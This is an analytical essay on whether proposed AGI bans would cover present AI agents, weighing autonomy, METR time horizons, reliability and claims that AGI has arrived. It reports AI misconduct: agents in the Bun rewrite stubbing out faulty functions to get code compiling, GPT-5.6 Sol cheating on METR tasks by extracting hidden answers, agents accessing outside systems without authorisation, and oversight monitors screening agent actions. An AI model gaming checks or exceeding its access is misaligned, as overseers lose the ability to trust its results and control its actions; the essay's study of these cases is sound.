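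The scale has two problems that a legislature would have to fix before using it. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so an agent that regularly consults a second agent could be at level 3 with no person involved. A statute would have to specify a human user. The difference between levels 4 and 5 can also be slight in practice. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs none, and that users who stop paying attention may approve whatever appears on the screen.

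Other scales use the same words differently. In the scale from Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which *Defining AI Agents* includes, the AI is the "consultant" at level 2 and contributes only when a person calls on it. In Feng's scale, the user is the consultant and the agent leads the work. A law that exempted "consultant-level" systems could therefore exempt very different products depending on which scale a court used. Another scale in *Defining AI Agents* limits its top level to systems that can perform all tasks without oversight or control, so a system must be general as well as autonomous to reach it.

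Researchers also disagree about where autonomy comes from. DeepMind's researchers suggest that AI reaches higher levels of autonomy as it becomes more capable, while Feng and colleagues treat the level as a developer's choice for any given model. Both are partly right, because a model's ability limits how much it can do unattended, and the product's design determines how much of that ability customers can use. A ban has to specify whether it regulates the model's ability or the product's design, and that decides how a court would treat a chat model.

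### "It is only a chat model"

A company could argue that its chat model is at level 1 because it answers a question and then waits, but this defence is weak against any text that covers what a system can easily become. The same weights can run for hours in a simple scaffold. The software engineer Jarred Sumner, whose large project with Claude is described below, gives a sketch, a few lines of code long, of the kind of loop he used. The loop takes a task from a list, has a model do it, gets two reviews, applies the corrections and moves on.

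In Feng's example, a developer can move an agent from level 2 to level 5 without changing its model or tools, by removing the points at which it stops for the user. Under Aguirre's phrase "can easily be made to", or the similar words in the first Sanders–Casar summary, a regulator could test the model with those stops removed.

The best reply is that the law should judge the system a company deploys, not everything someone could build from its weights. A model that could handle email well still cannot send any without access to it. Adding seats can turn a van into a minibus, but it would be strange to apply minibus rules to every van. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that follow this principle. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, based on its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer might have to renew the certificate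 after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a different environment.

Judging the deployed system also gives companies a reason to build in approvals and limits, since a cautious design would get lighter treatment. The approach works best when a company runs the model on its own computers and can control which tools customers connect. It works badly for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't control what people add to it.

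The argument would protect the leading companies less than it seems to, because they also sell agents. Those already deployed include Claude Code, which writes and runs software; OpenAI's always-on "dots"; and the Gemini feature that makes phone calls and payments. A court that judged each product separately might find that the plain chat window isn't autonomous but that these agents are.

### A million lines of code in 11 days

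In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that autonomy, including flexible long-range planning, still lagged in AI systems. A programming project from May 2026 shows how much agents have improved since then. Bun, a set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs, has more than 22 million monthly downloads. Its creator, Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes.

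*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner did the rewrite with Claude Code and a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. In a typical workflow, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for faults without seeing the writer's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. The new version added just over a million lines and passed Bun's entire test suite on six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

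Sumner did a good deal himself. Before the agents wrote any code, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, read the resulting guide, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. He then monitored the workflows on most days and had Claude change the instructions when something went wrong, such as when several copies of Claude were disrupting one another's work. Later, while trying to get the code to compile, the copies replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins until Sumner added a rule against such workarounds. At the end, he checked that the tests were really running and merged the code.

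The agents therefore did nearly all the work, but the project would probably have gone wrong without Sumner's corrections. He estimated that 11 days of one person's attention replaced about three years of engineering. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far more than anyone can read, so Sumner mostly checked samples, tests and the process. On Feng's scale, this is closest to level 3, because he could pause the work and change its direction.

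Whether this passes Aguirre's test depends on what "significant" means. Sumner's oversight was significant in the sense that it affected the outcome, but it was slight compared with the amount of work. Aguirre gives self-driving vehicles as examples of strong autonomy even though passengers choose the destination, so an agent doesn't fail the test just because a person set its goal. The better reading is that the Bun agents pass for this kind of task.

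However, the project was unusually suitable for agents. The old program already defined what the new one had to do, and over a million automatic checks could show whether it did. Few office jobs have anything comparable. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used. In July, the programmer Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun inside his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic had put the Rust version into its product. This partial outside check could not show how much human help the agents had received.

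### How much of AI research runs without people?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure is based on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above in August, but none of the work that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

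To reach AL5, a system has to find a problem, decide on a response, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement. This combines all three meanings of autonomy. An agent that finds a fault, repairs it and tests the repair would still fall short if an employee had to deploy the repair. Anthropic's statement that Claude is not fully autonomous in any measured area is therefore good evidence that Claude does not meet AL5, the strictest standard, but an agent that falls short of AL5 may still pass Aguirre's test.

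The 26 per cent figure is not strong evidence of unsupervised action either, because AL4 assumes that a person supervises. Other numbers that Anthropic released make the amount of supervision easier to judge. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports that a monitoring program screened every action before it took effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or more than 21,000 in total. According to Mint, a second program reviews the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

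Employees also see the results of the agents they direct, so those 50 cases are only part of the human review. But with more than a billion decisions in a month, people can have considered only a small share of them before they took effect. These agents mostly work without human oversight if the term means that a person considers each important step, but they are always under oversight if it means that people can watch and intervene when a warning reaches them. Aguirre's test does not settle whether a monitoring program counts as human oversight. The word "human" suggests that it should not, at least when no person sees what the program flags.

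Agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person's instructions, decisions or approvals, according to an Anthropic study that Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* covered in October. This is weaker evidence against autonomy than it seems, because it measures how long agents wait rather than how often they need help. An agent that works for two minutes under close supervision and waits eight for a reply has the same percentage as one that works alone for three hours and then waits twelve hours overnight. Managing agents had also become a substantial job in itself. The study found that setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026.

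The knowledge people contribute may matter more than how often they step in. In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that the agent produces more good work when its user understands the problem better, and concluded that coding agents do not replace this expertise. The pattern might have other causes, since experts may also choose more suitable tasks. It still fits Sumner's experience, in which knowledge of the old code shaped the instructions that thousands of later steps depended on.

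The best outside evidence is from November. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that assesses AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent 11 weeks examining unpublished data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI in research, though that share was very uncertain. Yet Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that researchers mostly used the models as assistants, and that progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions. METR saw signs that such contributions could soon matter more.

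Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a similar summary, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said METR concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". This limit is important, but it concerns the hardest part of one of the most demanding jobs in the world. A system that fails there could still run errands, write software or manage accounts with little oversight.

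Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic's own evidence also needs care. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that the report's survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions. The 26 per cent figure comes from work records, so it avoids those problems, but Anthropic still chose the records and the method.

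### Breaking limits and choosing goals

In 2026, AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta accessed outside computer systems without authorisation, according to MeriTalk. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to set up a small group of agents that ran without humans knowing.

The incidents are strong evidence of unsupervised action, because nobody authorized to approve the access had done so. They don't show that agents often behave this way when customers use them, but that matters less for a ban based on what a system can do, since a proven ability counts even if the system rarely uses it.

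An agent that breaks a rule to complete an assigned task has chosen a forbidden method, but a person still gave it the task, so the incidents don't prove that agents choose their own goals. Methods and goals are hard to separate, though, because long tasks require many intermediate goals. An agent asked to make a program faster has to decide which part to rewrite, and an agent given a vague request, such as "improve our website", has to decide almost everything.

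No published evidence establishes that an agent in ordinary use pursues large projects without a human request. An AI company would come closest if its models decided what research to do and then built their own successors. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a system that could design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and added, "We are not there yet". The company later found that no measured work had reached AL5, which supports the same conclusion.

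### The autonomy each ban requires

Most of the drafts need less autonomy than agents already have, or none at all. Full AGI in Aguirre's sense is the main exception.

| Text | Autonomy it requires | Do present agents have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's three-property test | Long tasks or complex actions without significant human oversight | Probably; chat models count too if they are easy to adapt |
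| Future of Life Institute's version | The same, in the system as supplied | Probably for agents, not for a plain chat window |
| Aguirre's full AGI | Nearly all mental work without help, up to running a company | No |
| S. 2938 | "Long-term autonomous operation" | Depends on how long and how closely people may watch |
| Sanders–Casar ban, general ability | None | Not relevant |
| Sanders–Casar ban, power over humanity | Carrying out a whole plan to disempower people, if "plan and execute" is in the bill | No evidence of it |
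| Sanders–Casar precursor traits | Unauthorised action for some traits | Yes, on the evidence of the 2026 incidents |
| *A Narrow Path*, AI that can break out | Getting out of the developer's environment without permission | Yes, in some cases |
| Superintelligence statement and MIRI's treaty | None | Not relevant |

None of these texts clearly requires a system to choose its own goals, so a developer gains little by showing that its agent only does what customers ask. The stronger defence under Aguirre's test is that customers supervise the agent closely and nobody could easily remove that supervision.

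Close supervision would not exempt a model from the Sanders–Casar ban on general ability, but requiring human approval might affect whether the bill's restriction on recursive self-improvement applies. If the introduced text covers only AI development "without human input", as one press account put it, a company might avoid the restriction by having an employee approve each new experiment. The work would then fall short of AL5, even if the employee paid little attention. If the text instead covers any AI that helps to build more capable AI, autonomy is irrelevant, and METR's finding that models already speed up Anthropic's research would be evidence that the restriction covers them.

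## Does unreliability keep present models outside the definition?

Unreliability keeps present models out of full AGI in Aguirre's sense, because a system that often fails at long tasks is not doing all human mental work at expert level. Unreliability is a weaker defence under the other texts, most of which refer to what a system can do without specifying how often it must succeed. A developer could still argue that a model that succeeds only some of the time does not have the ability. Whether this argument works depends on how often the model fails, whether it fails at random or always at the same tasks, and why the ban exists.

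### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can finish. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples alone. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours.

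METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock and averaged the times of those who succeeded. An agent then attempted each task about eight times, and METR recorded each attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent, METR fits a curve to these results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80 per cent horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, and a smaller β makes it shorter still.

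A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times come from people who were new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues ran a test using some of METR's own programming work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

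The table gives METR's results for four models. The current-suite figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026. The last column gives the 80 per cent horizon that a simple theory, explained below, predicts from the 50 per cent horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% | Predicted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
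| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 9% | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, current suite | 4.9 h | 49 min | 17% | 1 h 35 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 10% | 3.9 h |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 1 h 30 min | 23% | 2.1 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 h (estimate 17.4 h) | 3 h 6 min | 18% | 5.6 h |

Estimates of the longest horizons are the least certain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of the current suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. When METR (2026) released that suite, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the times for the rest. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's David Rein describes the measurement behind these results as "extremely noisy".

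### Compounding errors and half-lives

As in Aguirre's 20-step example, small risks add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time.

To explain METR's results, Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50 per cent horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of finishing two days' work.

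The theory also predicts the ratio between the two horizons. A model with an 80 per cent chance of completing each task has about a 51 per cent chance (0.8³) of completing three in a row, so its 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. The exact ratio is ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or 0.322. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, came close, with a ratio of 0.25. On the original suite, Opus 4.5 should have had an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes, but its measured horizon was only 27 minutes.

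Ord changed his mind in February 2026, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents are more likely to fail early in a task than late. He relied on an analysis by Hamilton (2026), who fitted a curve with an extra parameter, *k*, to METR's data. A *k* of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower *k* means that the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of around 0.6 for the models and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the 80 per cent horizon should be about 15 per cent of the 50 per cent one, which is close to the ratio for Opus 4.5 on the current suite.

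A ratio below 0.322 could also arise because failure rates differ between tasks, even if the rate within each task stays constant. Suppose an agent has constant failure rates that give it a half-life of one hour on half its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its average success rate would fall to 80 per cent at about 40 minutes and to 50 per cent at about three hours. The ratio of the first time to the second is 0.22.

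In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that METR's curves cannot separate these explanations when β is 1 or less, as it is in every row of the table. Zhao also examines repeated attempts at the same task and finds no evidence that failure becomes less likely as agents work. For five leading models in the original data, the results suggest that it becomes more likely. However, this is a single-author preprint, AI assistants did much of the mathematics, and the result depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with METR's data.

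Some of the gap also comes from the method. In March, METR (2026) fixed a statistical mistake that had generally lowered 80 per cent horizons, and the same note shows how much a few failures on very easy tasks can move the curve. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 80 per cent horizon would have almost doubled, to over two hours, while its 50 per cent horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. The mismatch with Ord's first theory is therefore good evidence that one constant failure rate does not describe all of METR's tasks, but weak evidence about what goes wrong within any one task.

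### Do agents fail at random?

In METR's data, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks near the model's 50 per cent horizon, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50 per cent success rate therefore reflects both consistent differences between tasks and variation between attempts at the same task.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models. Zhao reports that they found all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if the attempts were independent. Zhao also cites an analysis in which requiring an agent to succeed four times in a row made its 50 per cent horizon about 2.4 times shorter. Under Ord's constant failure rate, it would become four times shorter, because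 four attempts at a one-hour task would be as risky as one attempt at a four-hour task.

When a developer says that its model fails half the time at five-hour tasks, a regulator should ask which tasks it fails and whether it always fails the same ones. If it does, the model lacks some abilities but is dependable at other tasks. If the tasks it always completes include those the ban is meant to stop, its failures elsewhere are no defence.

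### When the test result depends on cheating

When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got three very different results. The model often succeeded by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) calls this behaviour cheating and detected more of it in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

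Sol's 50 per cent horizon is about 11.3 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) if these attempts count as failures, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. OpenAI had to approve the text before METR could publish it.

Whether cheating should count as failure depends on what the law is for. An employer would reject a program that passed its checks only because the agent had found the answers, so someone asking whether Sol can replace a programmer should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about loss of control would see it differently, because finding a hole in the test environment shows an ability to get around restrictions, even though it doesn't show that Sol could have done the assigned work.

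The problem also affects other models. For its Frontier Risk Report in May, METR examined successful attempts at tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 per cent of them illegitimate, according to Metavert.

Later estimates are harder to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes a chart by Benjamin Todd that puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated this figure from Anthropic's own capability index rather than measuring it on tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude that these capabilities are getting harder to measure in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

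### How agents do at whole jobs

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite way to score the result. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other people, change partway through, and leave room for disagreement about whether the result is good. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

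*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 complete freelance projects that professionals had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture and game development. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agents' work, and the best agent passed on only 2.5 per cent of the projects. The result dates from October 2025, before even Opus 4.5, so it is poor evidence about Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. It does show that an agent can do well on shorter tests and still rarely produce finished work that a client would accept.

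A more recent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them, and the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both of the papers the agents produced. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders might have favoured their own approach. Still, this was not a failure of reliability in the usual sense, because more attempts may not help an agent that can write and run experiments but cannot work out what they need to show.

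OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. It makes sense to count these as successes when judging whether agents are useful. But if a law is based on what an agent can do alone, a regulator should count only the tasks completed without intervention.

Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He finds that in real work at the companies, agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's tests gives horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, even though he had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

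Much of that gap may come from which people the agents are compared with. A specialist who knows the code might finish in 16 minutes what takes METR's contractors several hours. If contractors take ten times as long, which is within the range Kwa and colleagues found, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. Messier work could explain the rest. Naam's figures are strong evidence that agents cannot dependably do a specialist's afternoon of work, but they don't show that METR's results are wrong when agents are compared with people new to a project.

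### Measuring reliability separately

A success rate leaves out much of what engineers mean by reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on fields where failures can kill people, and divides reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way when rerun under the same conditions, how robust it is to changed conditions, whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. The paper treats all four as independent of capability, so a more capable model is not automatically more reliable.

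A law based on success rate would treat two agents alike if each completed 80 of 100 accounting tasks, even if they failed in different ways. One might always fail at the same 20, all involving foreign tax, and ask for help when it meets one. The other might fail at a different 20 each time and return confident wrong answers. A firm could give the first agent most of its accounts, but it would have to check everything the second one did.

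Poor reliability can also make a system more dangerous. An agent that works well in a company's test environment but behaves unpredictably when connected to a hospital's computers needs stricter rules than a dependable one. A developer who argues that a model is too unreliable to fall under the ban might therefore give the regulator another reason to restrict it.

### Best performance or dependable performance?

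If a ban exists to stop AI from replacing people, its definition should require dependable performance. An employee who gets one task in five wrong without noticing needs someone to check all five, and software with the same fault has not taken over the whole job. But such software can still reduce the number of jobs if one person can correct the work of many agents, as in the Bun project.

If a ban exists to prevent a catastrophe, a much lower success rate may be enough to bring a model under it. Suppose an agent has a one in five chance of breaking into a power company's control system on each attempt. If the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, it has a 67 per cent chance of getting in at least once in five attempts and 89 per cent in ten. A sensible safety rule would therefore not treat the agent as harmless just because most of its attempts fail.

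This argument has limits. Agents often fail at the same task every time, and repeating an attack they cannot carry out achieves nothing. A failed attempt may also alert the defenders. Some disasters would require a long chain of successes. An agent that succeeded at each step 99 per cent of the time, but could not recover from errors, would complete a 1,000-step plan about once in 23,000 attempts.

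However, agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. In a sample of failed attempts, Kwa and colleagues found that 12 of 31 by a 2023 version of GPT-4 involved repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 by o1. Unreliability therefore gives some protection against a long, fragile plan, but little against a short attack that someone can easily repeat.

If a law covers a system that "exhibits capabilities" above some level, the natural reading is that the system's best performance counts. Someone who runs a four-minute mile only once a month has still exhibited the ability to run one. A court would probably want more than a lucky guess, but it would not need to find that the system usually succeeds. The same reading fits "can" in Aguirre's autonomy test and in the superintelligence statement, and Sanders's phrase "capable of".

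The September release about the Sanders–Casar bill uses the phrase "exceeds human performance", which gives a developer a stronger argument. Performance can mean typical results, and a model that solves a problem once in five attempts does not typically solve it. But the comparison then has to include human failures. On METR's two sets of longer tasks, skilled people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. On Ord's reading of METR's original data, people's success rate fell to about 50 per cent for tasks of an hour and a half, but was still above 20 per cent at 12 hours. These people were working quickly on unfamiliar projects, so the figures understate what they could do in their own jobs. Even so, a court that required perfect reliability from models would be holding them to a higher standard than people.

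GPT-5 would pass about two-thirds of the tasks near its 50 per cent horizon if one successful attempt were enough, but about one-third if every attempt had to succeed. A ban on systems able to do "most" such tasks would cover GPT-5 under the first rule but not under the second.

Requiring a higher success rate mainly delays when a ban applies. METR finds that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons grow at similar rates, and Metavert gives a recent doubling time of about 129 days. The 50 per cent horizon of Mythos Preview is about 5.6 times its 80 per cent horizon, or roughly two and a half doublings. If the trend continues, a law that requires 80 per cent success on tasks of a given length would start to cover models about ten and a half months later than one that requires 50 per cent. At 99 per cent, the delay would be longer, but nobody can yet say by how much. Ord notes that two curves that fit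 METR's data about equally well give 99 per cent horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

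## Has AGI already arrived, and would that settle the legal question?

Several well-placed people say that AGI already exists. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters so when his company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X three days later that it had arrived. If they are right, a ban that defines AGI only by human-level breadth, as the first wording of the Sanders–Casar bill did, would cover Astra and the models that followed it. A ban whose definition requires autonomy would not necessarily cover them, because the most careful arguments that AGI is here leave autonomy out.

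### The argument from breadth

The claim predates Astra. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that ChatGPT and its rivals had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They contrasted these models with earlier programs such as MYCIN, which only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment. The new models could work across many topics, tasks, kinds of data and languages. They could also learn a task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. For example, a user could invent the word "equiantonyms", define it as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, and ask for some. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered this ability especially important because it extends a model's range beyond its training data to anything a user can describe.

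Their standard for competence was low. They granted that the models of 2023 made up court cases, got simple sums wrong and were not fully qualified to work as lawyers or doctors, even though they could pass the exams. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although later computers are faster and more reliable. On this view, the 2023 models were already AGI despite their unreliability, and more dependable models are better AGI. The argument left open whether and when such a model has agency.

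Most specialists did not go that far at the time. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, published that November, described AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and cited the essay as one extreme of expert opinion.

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at the University of California San Diego, made a fuller case in a Comment in *Nature*. They began with a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they require ability across many domains and strong performance within them. They do not require a mind that works like a human one, nor perfection or mastery of every field, which no person has.

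Chen and his colleagues weigh three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, along with competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They conclude that language models have reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third because few people reach it.

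They answer objections by asking whether the same defect would make us deny that a person is intelligent. They argue that stating falsehoods doesn't rule out intelligence, since people have false memories, and that lacking a body doesn't either, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

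They give the same kind of answer about autonomy. They write that "intelligence does not require autonomy", in a passage quoted under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. They accept that present models do not form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents typically start work only when a user sets a task. Johnson reports that they see the growing independence of AI systems as an urgent reason for responsible design and shared governance, though not as part of what makes a system intelligent.

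Readers of Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, raised several objections. Will Conner argued that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them, and that the comparison with the oracle does little to answer this. Daniel Story noticed that the article defines AGI by what humans can do, but then treats critics as biased for counting human tasks that need a body. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the same article, objects that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Tim Maudlin revived an old argument that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so good output alone does not prove intelligence.

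Maudlin's objection matters to whether a machine deserves the word "intelligent", but much less to a ban, because a table of stored answers that included a working weapon design would be just as dangerous. Conner's objection could change a legal result, because if a statute defined AGI as a system that forms its own goals, the concession by Chen and his colleagues would count against their conclusion.

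### What Brockman and Huang said

The announcements of September 2026 contained far less argument. In the spring, Brockman had put himself at "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. At Astra's launch he said "I think we're there", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). But he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes a report that when reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He was giving a personal judgement and did not announce that Astra had passed a test.

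According to The Next Web, OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company's 2018 charter also requires a high degree of autonomy. A model that only answered questions could meet the newer definition if its answers were good enough, but not the charter's. Anyone who relies on Brockman's statement in a legal argument would first have to establish which definition he meant.

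Huang had made a similar claim in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said "I think we've achieved AGI" and added that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable, Fortune (2026) reported. He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Fridman's test is unusual because a single lucky product could pass it, and it does not require most human abilities. Huang's post in September gave no definition of AGI.

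The AGI Society, a research association with its own journal, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. The two men's announcements are therefore weak evidence of what Astra can do, much weaker than the published test results.

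### The denials

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has disputed such claims since the first one. His *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023) answered Agüera y Arcas and Norvig within days. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, responds to the *Nature* article. It argues that the term "AGI" originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and cites Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a broad range of environments. A high score on a well-known test does not establish this competence, because a system prepared for the test may still struggle with the work the test is meant to predict.

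Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra impressive and was delighted that it wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in explicit symbols, an approach he had urged on the field for nearly a decade. He considered robustness the key question, and expected Astra to struggle with open-ended work and do best where someone can verify the answer. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he replied to Huang that Astra still fell short of conventional definitions of AGI.

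OpenAI's own results are consistent with that expectation. The AGI Society lists near-perfect scores in research mathematics, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, which are all tests of agents. This supports Marcus only modestly, because scores on different tests are not comparable and the AGI Society lists no human results beside them.

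The consultancy Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He co-wrote the ten-domain definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, yet he answered Huang with a different list, the ten tasks in his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Success at eight of them would count as strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. The complaint has some force. Three of the ten are to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay and make a Nobel-calibre discovery, so a system can't reach eight without doing at least one of these, which few people could do. However, Astra probably fails the ten-domain definition as well, because its lasting memory is weak, so Marcus may have reached the same answer with either test.

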